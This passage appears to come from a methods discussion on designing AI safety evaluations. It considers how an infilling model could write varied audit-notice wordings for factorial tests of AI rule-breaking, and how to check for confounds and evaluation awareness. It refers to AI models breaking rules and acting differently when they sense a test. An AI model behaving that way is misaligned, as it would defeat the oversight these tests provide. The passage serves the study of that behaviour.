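None of these experiments used an infilling model, so any account of how one could help is inference. The most obvious use would be to write many wordings of each version of a factor, so that researchers could check whether the effect remains stable across them. *Compared to What?* lists this approach among the standard remedies for a treatment that comes in several forms.

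Testing more wordings reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of words, but more runs of the same wording don't. Suppose the rate of rule-breaking varies between audit notices with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and varies just as much between sentences that don't mention an audit. A tester who compares one of each has an uncertainty of √2 × 4 ≈ 5.7 points from the choice of words. With 20 wordings of each, it falls to about 1.3 points. The tester could keep to 200 runs per version by making 10 with each wording.

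An infilling model could write these sentences into a fixed slot in the template, producing versions of similar length with and without an audit. This would work better for short factors, such as oversight, than for a goal conflict that runs to several paragraphs. It would also save some of the work of writing environments, but not the harder work of inventing situations in which all 12 factors make sense.

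However, infilling could break the independence that the factorial design relies on, because each fill depends on the surrounding text. If the prompt describes a bitter conflict between the AI and its managers, the model may write a sterner audit notice than it would in a friendly prompt. The wording of one factor would then depend on the setting of another, and the logistic formula could attribute part of the conflict's effect to the audit notice. To avoid this, a tester could generate all the sentences in a neutral prompt and use the same set everywhere, though some might fit their surroundings badly. The tester could then check whether the problem remains by using a classifier to predict the other factors from the inserted sentence alone.

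Before running the target model, the tester would also have to check that readers who haven't been told which version each sentence belongs to can tell which ones announce an audit. After the run, the generated sentences should have about the same average effect as a smaller hand-written set. The tester would also need to check for signs of evaluation awareness with each wording, because a clumsy notice may suggest a test even if a natural one does not.
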